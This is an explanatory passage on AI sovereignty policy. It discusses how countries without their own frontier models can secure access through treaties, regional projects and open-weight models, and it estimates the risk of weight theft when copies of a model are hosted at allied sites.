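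These countries can't easily build replacements. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guaranteed access by treaty or contract, shared regional projects, and open-weight models as a reserve. They also want governments to run models on computers in their own countries where possible. Open-weight models are only a partial safeguard, because the strongest now come from China, which could stop its companies from publishing new ones.

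These countries also have a strong interest in how well American companies guard their weights. Someone with a stolen model could attack their networks as easily as American ones, and many of these countries have weaker defences. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its government's computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. A country in that position could be harmed by a theft but has no say in the security of a company in California.

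Their two interests can conflict. If a government wants to run a leading closed model on its own soil, the developer has to place a copy of the weights there. Suppose that each of the 18 allies in the withdrawn export rule hosted a copy, and that each site had a 2% chance of a theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 30%.

An ally that wants its own copy would therefore have to protect it as well as the developer protects the original, and accept inspections to prove it. If it can't, it has to rely on access over the internet, and the United States showed in June that it can cut off that access.
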